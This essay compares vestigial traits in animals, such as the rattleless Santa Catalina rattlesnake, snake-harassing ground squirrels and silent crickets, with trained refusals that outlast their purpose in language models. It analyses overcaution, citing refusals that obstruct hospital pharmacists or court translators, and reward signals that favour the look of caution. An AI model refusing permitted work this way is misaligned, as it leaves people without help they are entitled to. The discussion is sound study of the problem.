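# Vestigial traits as a model for AI behaviours that outlive their purpose

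## Vestigial traits and trained habits

A vestigial trait is a feature of a living thing that natural selection once maintained for some effect but that no longer gives a net benefit. The best-known examples are body parts, such as the sunken eyes of cave fish, but behaviours can also outlast their usefulness. Similarly, an AI language model released into conditions that differ from its training sometimes keeps a trained habit, such as declining a certain kind of request, where the habit helps nobody or does harm. The biological idea might explain such habits, or it might only give them a vivid name.

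The rattlesnake *Crotalus catalinensis* lives only on Isla Santa Catalina, a Mexican island in the Gulf of California, and has almost no rattle. Other rattlesnakes gain a horny segment each time they shed their skin, and the loose segments knock together when the tail shakes. In this species, the base segment drops off at every shed, so a rattle never builds up, according to Save the Buzztails' conservation page *Santa Catalina Island Rattlesnake*. The snake still twitches its tail rapidly when people come close, but this makes no warning sound. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) lists the movement among about a dozen cases of behaviour that outlived whatever once maintained it.

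In other rattlesnakes, the noise frightens other animals. In the experiment reported in *The multimodal display of rattlesnakes is a deterring signal*, animals showed more fear of a snake-like stimulus than of a control, and even more when the stimulus was accompanied by a rattle. Species that share their range with rattlesnakes reacted most strongly. So the selected function of the shaking (the past effect that explains why selection kept it) was presumably to warn off animals that might eat the snake or step on it.

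It is less clear why the snakes lost the rattle. One explanation is that the island has no large mammals to warn. Another is that a silent snake might creep up on birds in the bushes more easily, but *Feeding Ecology of the Endemic Rattleless Rattlesnake, Crotalus catalinensis* (2007) reported that deer mice made up 70% of the diet. The snakes might instead hunt mice in the bushes, but Martins, Arnaud and Murillo-Quero (2008), in *Exploring Hypotheses about the Loss of the Rattle in Rattlesnakes*, found snakes on vegetation in only 7 of 92 sightings. Save the Buzztails still describes the species as the most tree-loving of the rattlesnakes, which is hard to reconcile with that count.

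The remaining explanation is that the snakes lost their rattles because the island has no mammals that threaten them. Hayes, Person and colleagues (2024), in *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, point out that several island populations have lost the rattle but still shake their tails. A lack of enemies doesn't by itself explain why the organ disappeared and the movement didn't. Their own snakes came from the other Santa Catalina Island, in California, where a different species has a working rattle and bites more readily than its mainland relatives. Rayner and colleagues partly answer the objection by noting that shaking uses little energy in related species, because the snakes do it so seldom, and that across many animals the body part tends to disappear before the behaviour. They also note that nobody has measured how much time the rattleless snakes spend shaking. The rattleless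 species split from its nearest relative about 3.67 million years ago, but it is not known when it lost its rattle.

### Selection and its leftovers

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others in their environment. A variant's fitness is roughly the average number of surviving offspring it leaves. Small differences in fitness add up over generations. Suppose that half the snakes in a population rattle and half do not, that the young take exactly after their parents, and that rattlers leave 2.1 surviving young for every 2.0 that silent snakes leave. Rattlers make up 51.2% of the population after one generation and about 92% after fifty. If every animal worth warning then disappears, so that both sorts leave 2.0, the rattlers' share stops rising. Only chance and the slow build-up of mutations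 can then lower it, unless rattling also causes snakes to leave fewer surviving young.

Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012) stress in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* that selection has no goal and depends only on how organisms fare, generation by generation, in the environments they actually meet. It can remove traits as well as build them. The four limbs of land vertebrates probably evolved once, while lizards and snakes alone have lost theirs as many as 25 times. Since loss is common, it is reasonable to ask why any particular useless trait persists.

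Charles Darwin made such leftovers part of the case for evolution. In *The Origin of Species*, he called them rudimentary organs, "bearing the plain stamp of inutility", and thought it impossible to name a higher animal without one. His examples include the undersized lobe of a snake's lung and the nipples of male mammals. He compared these organs to letters that remain in a word's spelling after speakers have stopped pronouncing them, but that still help show where the word came from (the passage is reproduced on Darwin Online).

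"Rudimentary" was an awkward choice, since in everyday English a rudiment is a beginning. Its replacement, "vestigial", comes from the Latin *vestigium*, a footprint, as ZooTerms' *vestigial* records. University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Vestigial* notes that the Oxford English Dictionary has no example of the word from before the middle of the nineteenth century, but by the 1890s anatomists used it freely. In 1893 the German anatomist Robert Wiedersheim listed 86 human organs that had become "wholly or in part functionless". *The Structure of Man*, the 1895 English translation of Wiedersheim, defines vestigial organs as those "formerly of greater physiological significance than at present". It also quotes a colleague, Osborn, who called certain muscles of the arm and leg "mere pensioners of the body", because they received nutrition in return for past services.

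Some entries on the 1893 list are no longer considered vestigial. Alongside familiar examples such as wisdom teeth, the appendix and the muscles of the outer ear, it includes certain valves in the veins and the pituitary body, a gland at the base of the brain that controls growth and much of the body's chemistry. An anatomist at the time had little chance of seeing what the pituitary was for, since physiologists did not coin the word "hormone" until 1905. The list also includes men's nipples, which probably never had a function in men. Embryos of both sexes develop them before the sexes diverge, which makes them a by-product, a trait that spread because it accompanied something useful. Later writers extended the list to 180 items, and in 1925 the zoologist Horatio Newman told the court at the Scopes trial, a Tennessee case about the teaching of evolution, that these made a man "a veritable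 walking museum of antiquities".

Both mistakes are easy to repeat with a language model. An observer may conclude that a habit has no purpose because they cannot see one, or assume that a useless habit once had a purpose when it may never have had one.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually many billions of them, set during training.

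Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can continue almost any document in a plausible way, but it is not yet an assistant. It may answer a question or follow it with five more, because lists of questions are also common in the text.

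The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of the responses the developer wants, using the same loss as before. People or other models write these examples. A few thousand good ones can turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions politely. If the examples include refusals, the model also learns to refuse.

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward signal gives each one a number. The number may come from a second model that predicts which response human raters would prefer, from a model that applies written rules, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. In the simplest version of the method, the change to the weights is proportional to

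(r − b) × ∇ log p(response | prompt)

where r is the response's score, b is the average score, and the last term is the direction in weight-space that makes this response more likely. A response that scores 0.9 against an average of 0.6 becomes more probable, and one that scores 0.3 becomes less so. The formula has no term for what the developer had in mind. If long, apologetic answers happen to score well, the model will write long, apologetic answers. Developers also mix and repeat these stages, so the order here is a simplification.

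After the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing in ordinary use. The conversation, instructions added by a business, and notes saved from earlier sessions can still alter what the model writes, because they are part of its input, but they don't change the weights. If a user's explanation turns a refusal into an answer on Monday, the model will probably refuse again in a new conversation on Tuesday, unless a saved note includes the explanation. Changing the underlying tendency requires training the model again.

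### What a trained refusal is

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, sometimes with a reason or a safer alternative. A trained refusal comes from a disposition, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, which fine-tuning or reinforcement learning put into the weights. A filter, by contrast, is a separate program that blocks text entering or leaving the model. An engineer can switch off a filter in a minute but can't do the same with a disposition.

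Developers train models to refuse some requests for several reasons. Pretraining text includes instructions for making weapons and malicious software, and a model with no further training will continue such text as readily as any other. A released model may answer millions of people, and the developer can rarely check who is asking or why. Some of those people are planning to hurt someone or are at risk of harming themselves. Developers also have to obey the law and want to protect their reputations.

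Developers cannot list every dangerous request in advance, so they train a model on a sample and rely on it to generalise to the rest. This generalisation can also lead the model to treat harmless requests as dangerous. If the word "kill" appears in training mostly in requests that the model should decline, a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process may get a lecture. Declining a request that the developer's own policy would allow is called over-refusal. A refusal that follows the policy can still do harm if the policy is wrong for the setting where the model is working.

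### The proposed parallel

The comparison pairs the parts of the evolutionary story with the parts of the training story:

| In animals | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, which adjusts the weights |
| Fitness | The loss or the reward signal |
| Genes | Weights |
| The ancestral environment | The training distribution: the range of inputs that training covered |
| A new habitat | Deployment: the inputs that arrive after release |
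| The selected function of a trait | The effect that explains why training kept a disposition |

Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations with anonymous members of the public, and it learns to refuse questions about lethal doses of common medicines. Raters scored those refusals highly because some people who ask such questions are thinking of suicide. A hospital then puts the model on workstations in a locked pharmacy, where staff need the same figures to set safety limits. There the refusal protects nobody and slows down people whose work is protecting patients. It looks much like a tail shaking on an island with nothing to warn. But if the hospital also gives patients access to the model, the refusal serves some of its original purpose again, and calling it useless would be a mistake, as it was with the pituitary.

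The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. One is that the snakes that reached the island kept breeding there, so selection could act on them under the new conditions, and the rattle eventually disappeared. A released model's weights stay fixed whether or not its refusals hinder users, so it is unsurprising that a habit persists within a single version. Persistence needs explaining when a developer retrains the model, perhaps trying to remove the habit, and the habit remains.

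The analogy is also loose about who benefits. A trait benefits a snake by helping it leave offspring, while a model's refusal is supposed to benefit other people, namely the user, a possible victim or the developer. Their interests can diverge. A refusal that harms a pharmacist may still earn a high score in the next round of training, in which case it still has a function in training.

Three claims are therefore worth testing, and each could be false even if the one before it were true. The first and most modest is that some model behaviours are vestigial, meaning that training maintained them for an effect that no longer brings a net benefit. Testing this requires evidence of what the behaviour once did, as well as evidence that it brings no net benefit now. The claim would be false if models' odd habits were errors and by-products from the start.

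Some harmful refusals may be among these vestiges. Others may come from a misleading cue, like the programmer's "kill", or from a policy that was bad from the start. A developer would need a different fix for each cause.

The most ambitious claim is that biology predicts which behaviours will last. Rayner and colleagues suggest that a useless behaviour persists more easily when the animal seldom performs it, so that it does little harm, or when it relies on the same parts of the nervous system as behaviours the animal still needs. The comparison would be useful to developers, rather than just a figure of speech, if rarely triggered refusals, or refusals closely tied to useful caution, also survived retraining better than others.

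## What it means for a trait to lose its function

Anyone who calls the rattleless snake's tail-shaking useless assumes that it once had a purpose. Biologists and philosophers mainly use "function" to mean either what a part contributes now or why the part is there.

The philosopher Robert Cummins defined function in 1975 without mentioning history or purpose. On his definition, a scientist chooses some capacity of a system and explains it by the simpler capacities of the system's parts. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that explanation. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, call this a causal role and show that anatomists rely on it. Someone studying how a fish's jaw crushes things might find a muscle that moves a bone into position to support the grinding. Moving that bone is the muscle's function in the jaw, however the muscle evolved and whatever the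 fish crushes. A trait's current use, meaning what it does now for the animal that has it, is a causal role.

Causal roles are easy to find, though, and they need not explain why a part exists. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that the liver has a causal role in the body's capacity to die of liver flukes, because the flukes live in it. The liver's selected functions, such as storing glycogen and secreting bile, do help explain why livers exist, because ancestors whose livers did these things left more offspring. Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, defined the function of a part as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. Ruth Millikan's broader definition covers phrases such as "pass the salt" as well as organs. Roughly, an item has a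 function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and exists partly because they did it.

A trait can fail at its function or lose it only in the historical sense of "function". A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping is why animals have hearts. In the causal-role sense, as Garson (2024) observes in *Functions and Populations*, a crushed kneecap isn't malfunctioning; it has merely stopped doing some of the things it did before. Similarly, a causal-role analysis of the snake's tail would show that it made noise in the ancestors and is now silent, and also that it has become lighter. It gives no reason to think that the shaking was for the noise rather than the weight.

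Amundson and Lauder reply that the historical sense is much harder to apply. An anatomist can measure what a muscle does, but it is "virtually impossible" to establish which of its effects selection favoured in the distant past. This is a serious problem in studying snakes and perhaps a smaller one in studying language models, because a developer may still have the prompts, the scores and the instructions to raters. Outsiders usually have none of these and have to guess at a refusal's history from the model's present behaviour, much as a biologist does with an animal.

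### When a function lapses

If a trait's function is any effect for which selection ever favoured it, as the plain historical definition holds, no trait can become vestigial. The human appendix would keep its old function for ever, because the history of selection doesn't change. Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, therefore count only recent selection, a position known as the modern history view. This view also accounts for traits whose function has changed. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones because they stored phosphates, but most biologists would say their functions today are flight and support.

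A trait loses its function when it has gone without selection for long enough, and Griffiths ties that length of time to the supply of mutations. Given the mutation rate and the size of the population, enough variants should have appeared for a useless trait to have degenerated noticeably. Suppose that one newborn snake in 50,000 carries a new mutation that weakens the tail-shaking. Such a mutant will appear about once every 100 generations in a population with 500 births per generation, but about once every generation in a population with 50,000. The same period of uselessness could therefore make the behaviour a vestige in the large population but not in the small one.

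A trait is a vestige relative to a past function if it has not contributed to fitness by performing that function for the required period. If this is true of all its past functions, it is a vestige outright. Darwin thought that some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for a bite and later also to express anger. In humans only the expression remains, so on Griffiths's account tooth-baring is a vestige relative to biting, though not outright. The required period is long because otherwise a trait would lose its function in every bad season and regain it in the next good one.

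Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that many clearly useful traits may have undergone no recent selection for what they do. Selection requires heritable differences that affect fitness, and an important trait may have few left, partly because selection favours genomes that protect such traits from mutation. Schwartz cites an experiment in which researchers introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits most important to fitness varied least. Even when variants do arise, they may die out for reasons unrelated to what the trait does now. For example, if chicks with feathers badly shaped for flight also lose heat faster and die of cold before they ever try to fly, then selection has preserved good flight feathers for their warmth, not for flight.

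A gene called Syk raises the same difficulty as the imaginary chick. Researchers who wanted to study its role in immune cells bred mice without it, and most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. If only recent selection counts, biologists could hardly ever be confident that hearts are for pumping blood. Godfrey-Smith had accepted the risk that many statements about function will turn out to be false if traits persist mainly through inertia. Schwartz replies that this risk becomes far greater once selection in the distant past no longer counts, which seems right for a definition meant to capture how biologists talk.

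Schwartz proposes that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and if that effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. The modern history view combines these two conditions, but Schwartz separates them, so nobody has to show that selection acted recently. The eyes of naked mole rats meet the historical condition but have not let the animals see for a long time, so they have lost their function.

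The choice between these accounts matters more for a language model than for a mole rat. A released model's weights stay fixed, so no variants appear, and on a literal reading of Griffiths the waiting period never ends. A refusal could be useless for ten years without becoming a vestige. Counting rounds of retraining instead of years would still rule out vestiges within a single version. On Schwartz's account, a refusal loses its function when it stops being useful, whether or not anybody retrains the model. But a refusal could then lose its function with a pharmacist at nine o'clock and regain it with a patient at ten, which is the kind of instability Griffiths wanted to avoid. It helps to judge usefulness across a setting, meaning a particular group of users over a stated period, rather than in each conversation.

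### Whether a vestige has to shrink

The sunken eyes of cave fish suggest that a vestige must be a reduced version of something. Rayner and colleagues cite the biologists Fong, Kane and Culver for this stricter definition, under which a trait must have diminished as well as lost its value. The definition has some merit, because reduction is evidence that selection no longer maintains a trait, whereas a trait that shows no reduction may have a use that nobody has noticed.

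Griffiths rejects the requirement that a vestigial trait must have decayed, because disuse doesn't always lead to decay. A new function can keep an old trait intact, as with tooth-baring, and a trait can't decay if no variants arise. Rayner and colleagues also leave the requirement out, partly because an animal's behaviour varies so much between occasions that a modest reduction is hard to detect. In one of their examples, Baltic clams from waters without predatory crabs burrow away from crabs about as strongly as clams that live among them. Desert bighorn sheep that no longer meet ticks still groom themselves, but not much compared with other hoofed animals. Under the stricter definition, only the sheep's grooming could be vestigial, although both behaviours persist without the threat they protect against.

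The looser definition suits language models better. A habit can't dwindle while a model's weights are fixed, and it would be odd to conclude from that alone that a model can have no vestiges. But under the looser definition, it matters more to show that a behaviour is useless, because there is no withered organ to point to as evidence.

Griffiths and Rayner's team agree about shrinkage but disagree about when a trait has lost its function. For Griffiths, a trait stops being functional when its old effect contributes nothing. Rayner and colleagues ask whether the trait gives a *net* benefit, so a behaviour that still helps a little can be vestigial if it does more harm than good. They would also not count human tooth-baring as vestigial, because it is useful now. A refusal that protects one user in a million and obstructs thousands is still functional by Griffiths's standard, but vestigial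 by Rayner's if those thousands lose more than the one user gains. Net benefit is the better standard here, since almost any refusal will help somebody eventually.

### Whether training can give a disposition a function

All of this assumes that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give behaviours functions. Training modifies a single system, rather than changing a population through differences in which members survive and reproduce.

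Garson argues that a trait need not reproduce to have a function. On this wider theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals within a population. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The habit of crying piercingly then outlasts the alternatives because it brings the father, and Garson sees no good reason to deny that the habit has a function just because cries don't reproduce.

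Garson's theory risks implying that far too many things have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Critics then imagined rocks that do wear each other down, whether in a heap, tumbling down a mountain or in a rock tumbler. Garson's revised theory requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. This excludes the rocks in a tumbler, which damage each other but don't use anything up.

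A model's dispositions seem to share a resource, because the probabilities of all the possible responses to a prompt add up to 100%. If reinforcement learning raises refusals from 60% to 90%, other responses must fall from 40% to 10%. Garson counts an infant's cries as competing, and they do so in much the same way, since the infant can make only one at a time. It is therefore hard to see why the model's responses would not count too, even though one might object that the fixed total is bookkeeping rather than competition.

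Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in listing selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of function, without a general theory to unite them. Selection acts on populations and learning acts on single systems, but in both cases feedback from the environment determines which features survive. A feature's function is the effect that caused the process to preserve it. Listing the processes separately avoids the puzzle about populations, but it doesn't explain why these processes belong on the list and others don't. Imagine a cracked pipe whose fumes overcome every repairer before they can seal it. Poisoning repairers helps to explain why the crack is still there, but nobody would call that the crack's function. Butlin's partial answer is that forms of learning themselves come from natural selection or from design, so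 they have functions of their own.

Butlin also requires much less for a system to have functions than for it to have goals. On this account, a system has goals only if its training was sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards, as in reinforcement learning. An image classifier has functions but no goals. A refusal can therefore have a function, and lose it, even if the model isn't trying to achieve anything by refusing.

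Supervised fine-tuning fits less well, because nobody reads the model's own attempts and reacts to them. If a refusal learned this way has a function, that function probably comes from the people who wrote the example and chose a refusal for the effect they expected it to have. Griffiths allows for this with human artefacts. Designers compare alternatives in their heads and keep the one that seems to work best, which is a kind of selection even if the rejected versions never existed.

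Philosophers of language models have mostly asked whether training lets a model's internal states mean something, but to answer that they have also had to consider whether training gives those states functions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) thought it unclear whether training includes the right kind of selection and suggested that learning alone might be enough. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the two now hold that training is a form of selection through learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise calls training a form of artificial selection.

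The remaining doubts are mainly about pretraining. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) objects that it is hard to find anything in pretraining to give a model functions directed at things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that this is because pretraining rewards a probable continuation even if it is false. In later stages of training, human raters can mark a response down because it is false or harmful. Trained refusals generally come from these stages, so the case that they have a function is stronger than it is for a quirk picked up from the pretraining text.

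### What a refusal is for

Even if training gives behaviours functions, it is not obvious which effect of a refusal is its function. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually food, so its function is to catch food. In reinforcement learning, a refusal lasts because it scores well. The score often comes from a reward model, which stands in for human raters, and raters prefer responses that look responsible to them. Nobody in danger reads the responses a model produces during this training, so the refusal can't have been reinforced because it protected people, in the way that the frog's habit lasted because it caught food.

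Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who select for long tails because they wrongly believe that a long tail makes a pigeon faster. The breeders intend the tail for speed. But natural selection can work only through effects that a trait really has, so the tail's biological function is to make breeders think, wrongly, that it is useful. Likewise, a developer might intend a model's refusals to protect people, while the reward favoured the appearance of caution. In a good training scheme, the intended purpose and the rewarded effect largely coincide.

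So a refusal may be for something in the sense that the reward favoured it, that the developer intended it, or that it benefits people. Any one of these can lapse while the others remain. Take again the refusal to give lethal doses of common medicines:

- In a locked hospital pharmacy, it no longer benefits anyone. It would still score well under the old rating instructions, and a developer with one policy for all customers would still want it.
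- If the developer adopts a new scoring system that penalises every refusal, the reward no longer favours it. The developer may still want the model to refuse, and in a public app the refusal may still protect people at risk of suicide.
- If customers complain and the developer drops the policy to please them, the refusal is no longer intended. It may go on protecting some people, and an old reward model that is still in use may go on scoring it highly.

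Harriet Fagerberg, a philosopher of medicine, has criticised Garson's theory because it can give one trait contrary functions. For example, the brain's reward system might have evolved to pursue food and sex, then learned to pursue cocaine instead. Garson accepts this consequence and finds it interesting. It is also useful when the theory is applied to a language model, because a conflict between what the reward favoured and what the developer intended shows where training went wrong.

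### A test for vestigial dispositions

These distinctions can be combined into a test. A disposition is vestigial in a given setting if:

1. training reinforced it for some effect;
2. that effect no longer brings a benefit in this setting;
3. the disposition persists there;
4. no other benefit maintains it.

The effect in the first condition can be one that raters or developers expected, as with Griffiths's artefacts, if they rewarded the behaviour because of that expectation. "Benefit" means a net benefit to people, including the developer, not a high score. This departs from biology, where a trait that selection still favours is not vestigial on any of the accounts above. A refusal can pass this test while the current reward signal still favours it. Anyone who uses the test should record whether the reward still favours the behaviour, because if it does, retraining with the same reward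 would only strengthen the habit.

Suppose a developer discovers people using its model to translate threats into languages they don't speak. The developer tells raters to prefer refusals, and after training, the model declines 95 out of 100 such requests. Later, a court starts using the model to translate messages that police found on defendants' phones, and the model declines many of those too.

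The rating instructions are good evidence for the first condition, but training a second copy of the model without those ratings would give better evidence. If the copy refused just as often, the refusals would have some other source, perhaps a general tendency to avoid violent language, and would be a by-product rather than a vestige.

The refusals originally stopped threats from reaching people. The messages on the phones have already reached their recipients, so refusing to translate them stops no threats and delays the trial. That satisfies the second condition as long as only court staff can use the system. In an app open to the public, the same refusals from the same weights would still be useful.

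To check whether the tendency persists, a clerk could submit 100 old messages and count the refusals. One refusal proves little, because a model's responses vary by chance. The clerk should also tell the model that the messages are evidence. If the refusals then stop, the tendency is still in the weights, but a standing instruction would be enough to keep it from causing trouble in this setting.

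The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A refusal sends the clerk to a human translator, who may catch errors that the model would have made. That could be valuable in a criminal trial, even though it has nothing to do with stopping threats. If the court already has a sworn translator check every message, the refusal adds nothing and the disposition is vestigial. Otherwise, the refusal may be protecting defendants from mistranslated evidence. The disposition would then be vestigial only relative to its original purpose, and removing it could do harm unless the court first found another way to check the translations.

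## Why animal behaviours persist after selection stops

Biologists call selection relaxed when the pressure that maintained a trait has weakened or disappeared and nothing selects against it. They call selection reversed when the trait has become harmful, so that animals without it leave more offspring. Rayner and colleagues expect a trait to disappear much sooner under reversed selection.

A single change can relax selection on males and reverse it on females. Some arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, have switched to reproducing without sex. Any males that still appear father few or no offspring, so their courtship hardly affects the next generation. But a female that uses energy on mating has less left for eggs. Rayner and colleagues report that courtship and mating behaviours tend to last longer in males than in females of these species. Willingness to mate also fell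 rapidly in all-female laboratory lines of fruit flies, though by different amounts in different lines.

### How long a useless trait should last

Under relaxed selection, a trait decays because copying errors break the genes behind it and nothing weeds out the broken copies. Suppose that a fraction u of the intact copies break in each generation. The share still intact after t generations is

(1 − u)^t

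If u is 0.00001, meaning that mutation disables one in 100,000 intact copies each generation, half the copies are still intact after about 69,000 generations and 5% after 300,000. If the trait needs ten such genes and fails when any one of them breaks, its half-life drops to about 6,900 generations. Biologists rarely know the right value of u for a behaviour. One of the few field estimates of such decay comes from the trembling aspen, a tree that can spread for centuries by sending up new stems from its roots. Older clones make less viable pollen, and Lahti, Johnson and colleagues put the loss of sexual fitness at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year in *Relaxed selection in the wild*.

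Reversed selection removes a trait faster than mutation alone. Suppose that animals with the trait leave 99 young for every 100 that other animals leave, a selective disadvantage, s, of 0.01. Each generation, the ratio of animals without the trait to animals with it grows by a factor of 100/99. If 0.1% of the population lacks the trait at the start, the ratio is 1 to 999, and it takes about 690 generations to reach 1 to 1. After another 690, only 0.1% of the animals still have the trait. Mutation alone, at the rate in the earlier example, would need about 690,000 generations to make the trait that rare.

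This calculation assumes that some animals already lack the trait. If none do, selection can't remove it until a suitable mutation appears. Père David's deer have lived in captivity for about 800 years, with few ticks or none, and still groom themselves much as tick-infested animals do. All of them descend from 18 captive animals, and Rayner and colleagues suggest that such a small group may have carried too little genetic variation for the grooming to disappear.

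The harm a trait does can also depend on the environment. Lahti and colleagues separate constitutive costs, which come with having a trait, from contingent costs, which arise only in certain environments. The threespine stickleback, a small fish, has bony plates that protect it from predators in the sea. Young sticklebacks that grow these plates grow more slowly in fresh water, but not in salt water. So when sticklebacks colonised lakes with few predators, the armour became less useful and also began to slow the growth of their young.

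Many behaviours do little harm until something triggers them. Suppose that fleeing from a harmless stick reduces an animal's number of young by 1%, but only one animal in 1,000 ever meets such a stick. The average disadvantage across the population, s, is then 0.00001. Luck also changes a population between generations, because some animals drown and others find a rich patch of food, whatever their genes. In a population of effective size N (roughly the number of animals that breed), luck outweighs selection when s is smaller than about 1/(2N). With 10,000 breeding animals this threshold is 0.00005, five times s, so selection has almost no effect on the habit. With a million breeding animals selection would outweigh luck, but a variant that doesn't flee from sticks would still take about 690,000 generations to spread from 0.1% to half the population.

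### Squirrels without snakes

California ground squirrels harass the rattlesnakes and gopher snakes that eat their pups. A squirrel creeps towards the snake with its body stretched out, waves its tail from side to side and throws sand with its forepaws. In *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) tested 80 wild-caught adults, half from five sites where both snakes were common and half from five where they were rare or absent. Each squirrel met a caged rattlesnake and a caged gopher snake, five days apart. Every squirrel treated both snakes as dangerous, and the two groups waved their tails and threw sand about equally often.

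Rayner and colleagues estimate that selection relaxed in such populations 70,000 to 300,000 years ago. If a generation lasts a year and u, the chance that a mutation breaks an intact gene copy in one generation, is 0.00001, between half and 95% of the intact copies should have broken by now. Since every squirrel still recognised snakes, either the relevant mutations are much rarer than that or something still maintains the ability. Coss and Biardi suggest that squirrels also use the same perceptual system for other things.

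The defence had deteriorated somewhat. Squirrels from the sites with few or no snakes were more agitated, judging by how far their tail hair stood up, and spent more time within striking distance of the gopher snake. The separate actions had lasted better than their coordination. Squirrels from snake-rich sites combined watching, approaching and harassing in consistent ways, but the other group had lost most of these links.

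In *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990) used a rat as a comparison to check whether California squirrels were reacting to snakes in particular or to any strange animal. The squirrels came from a snake-rich area but had never met a snake. Above ground, they waved their tails only at the snake, and in a burrow they harassed the snake more than twice as much as the rat. So the response is specific to snakes and doesn't have to be learned, although the experiment didn't test whether it is equally specific in populations that have lived without snakes for 70,000 years.

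Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about 3 million years, treated the snake and the rat alike. At the mutation rate in the example, almost no intact copies would remain after that long. But the Arctic squirrels still made many of the same movements. Coss and Biardi note that several threw sand vigorously at a caged cat. Squirrels also use these movements to dig burrows, which may be why the movements outlasted the ability to recognise a snake.

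The squirrels' resistance to rattlesnake venom fell by about 59% in one population over an estimated 9,000 years without rattlesnakes. Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993) reported this in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)*, after measuring how well blood serum bound to venom. A steady decline at that pace would halve resistance about every 7,000 years, ten times as fast as in the single-gene example. This may be because resistance depends on many genes, or because maintaining it burdens the squirrels; *Physiological Stress Integrates Resistance to Rattlesnake Venom* describes their defences as a potential burden. Yet according to UC Davis, blood from squirrels in the city of Davis neutralised the venom as well as blood from squirrels in rattlesnake country, although the Davis squirrels' ancestors had lived without rattlesnakes for 6,000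 to 9,000 years. The squirrels are a standard example of behaviour outlasting physiology, but the size of the gap depends on the population.

### Silent crickets and relocated guppies

Crickets sing by rubbing their forewings together. In Hawaii, the song of the male field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus* attracts females, but also a fly whose larvae burrow into the singer and eat him. A mutation called flatwing removes the sound-making structures from the wings, which hides males from the fly. Johnson and colleagues report that the share of silent males on Kauai rose from near zero to 91% in 16 to 20 generations. If the mutation began at a frequency of 0.1%, the simple model above implies that its carriers left roughly 60% to 80% more young than other crickets in every generation.

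Silent male crickets still make the wing movements used for singing. In *Vestigial singing behaviour persists after the evolutionary loss of song in crickets*, Schneider, Rutz and colleagues put reflective markers on the wings of nine silent males and seven normal ones and compared 16 features of their movements. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being silent also saves the males hardly any energy. In a related species, singing takes about four times as much energy as resting, but only 0.05% of the energy becomes sound.

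In *Can behaviour impede evolution?*, Rayner, Schneider and Bailey tested whether male crickets in silent populations had begun to spend less time on the movements of singing. They filmed 342 males from four populations for two hours each. In two of the populations, every male was silent. Silent males had first appeared on those populations' islands about 48 and 56 generations earlier. To keep the comparison fair, the team raised all the crickets in the laboratory and cut away the part of the wing that normal males need to make a sound. Males from the silent populations spent just as long on the movements as the others.

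Fifty generations is a short time for selection to remove a behaviour, although the researchers found the behaviour's persistence surprising. If one cricket in 1,000 had no urge to sing and gained a 1% advantage from it, such crickets would make up only 0.17% of the population after 50 generations. Even a 10% advantage would bring them to just 16%. The persistence is harder to explain if crickets already differed genetically in how much they sang, because selection could then have favoured those that sang less from the start. Earlier studies did find that calling is partly heritable, so the persistence still needs explaining, though perhaps less than the result alone suggests.

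In Trinidad, guppies that live among many predators swim in tight schools. Where predators are scarce, schooling should be a disadvantage, because fish in a school are worse at defending patches of food. Researchers moved guppies from a dangerous stream to a safer one and tested their descendants 16 years later, after about 50 generations. The males had become more brightly coloured and the size of the offspring had changed, but the fish seemed to school as much as before. Magurran, Seghers and colleagues (1992) reported in *Behavioural consequences of an artificial introduction of guppies (Poecilia reticulata) in N.Trinidad* that a different population did show weaker defences after about 100 generations, so the loss of such behaviours seems to be delayed rather than permanently prevented.

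Other documented cases fit the arithmetic reasonably well. Rayner and colleagues note that most examples of persistent harmful behaviours span fewer than 100 generations, whereas apparently harmless behaviours have lasted for many thousands of years. Some birds may have kept throwing foreign eggs out of their nests for up to 3 million years after cuckoos or similar parasites stopped exploiting them.

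### Why a behaviour might outlast a body part

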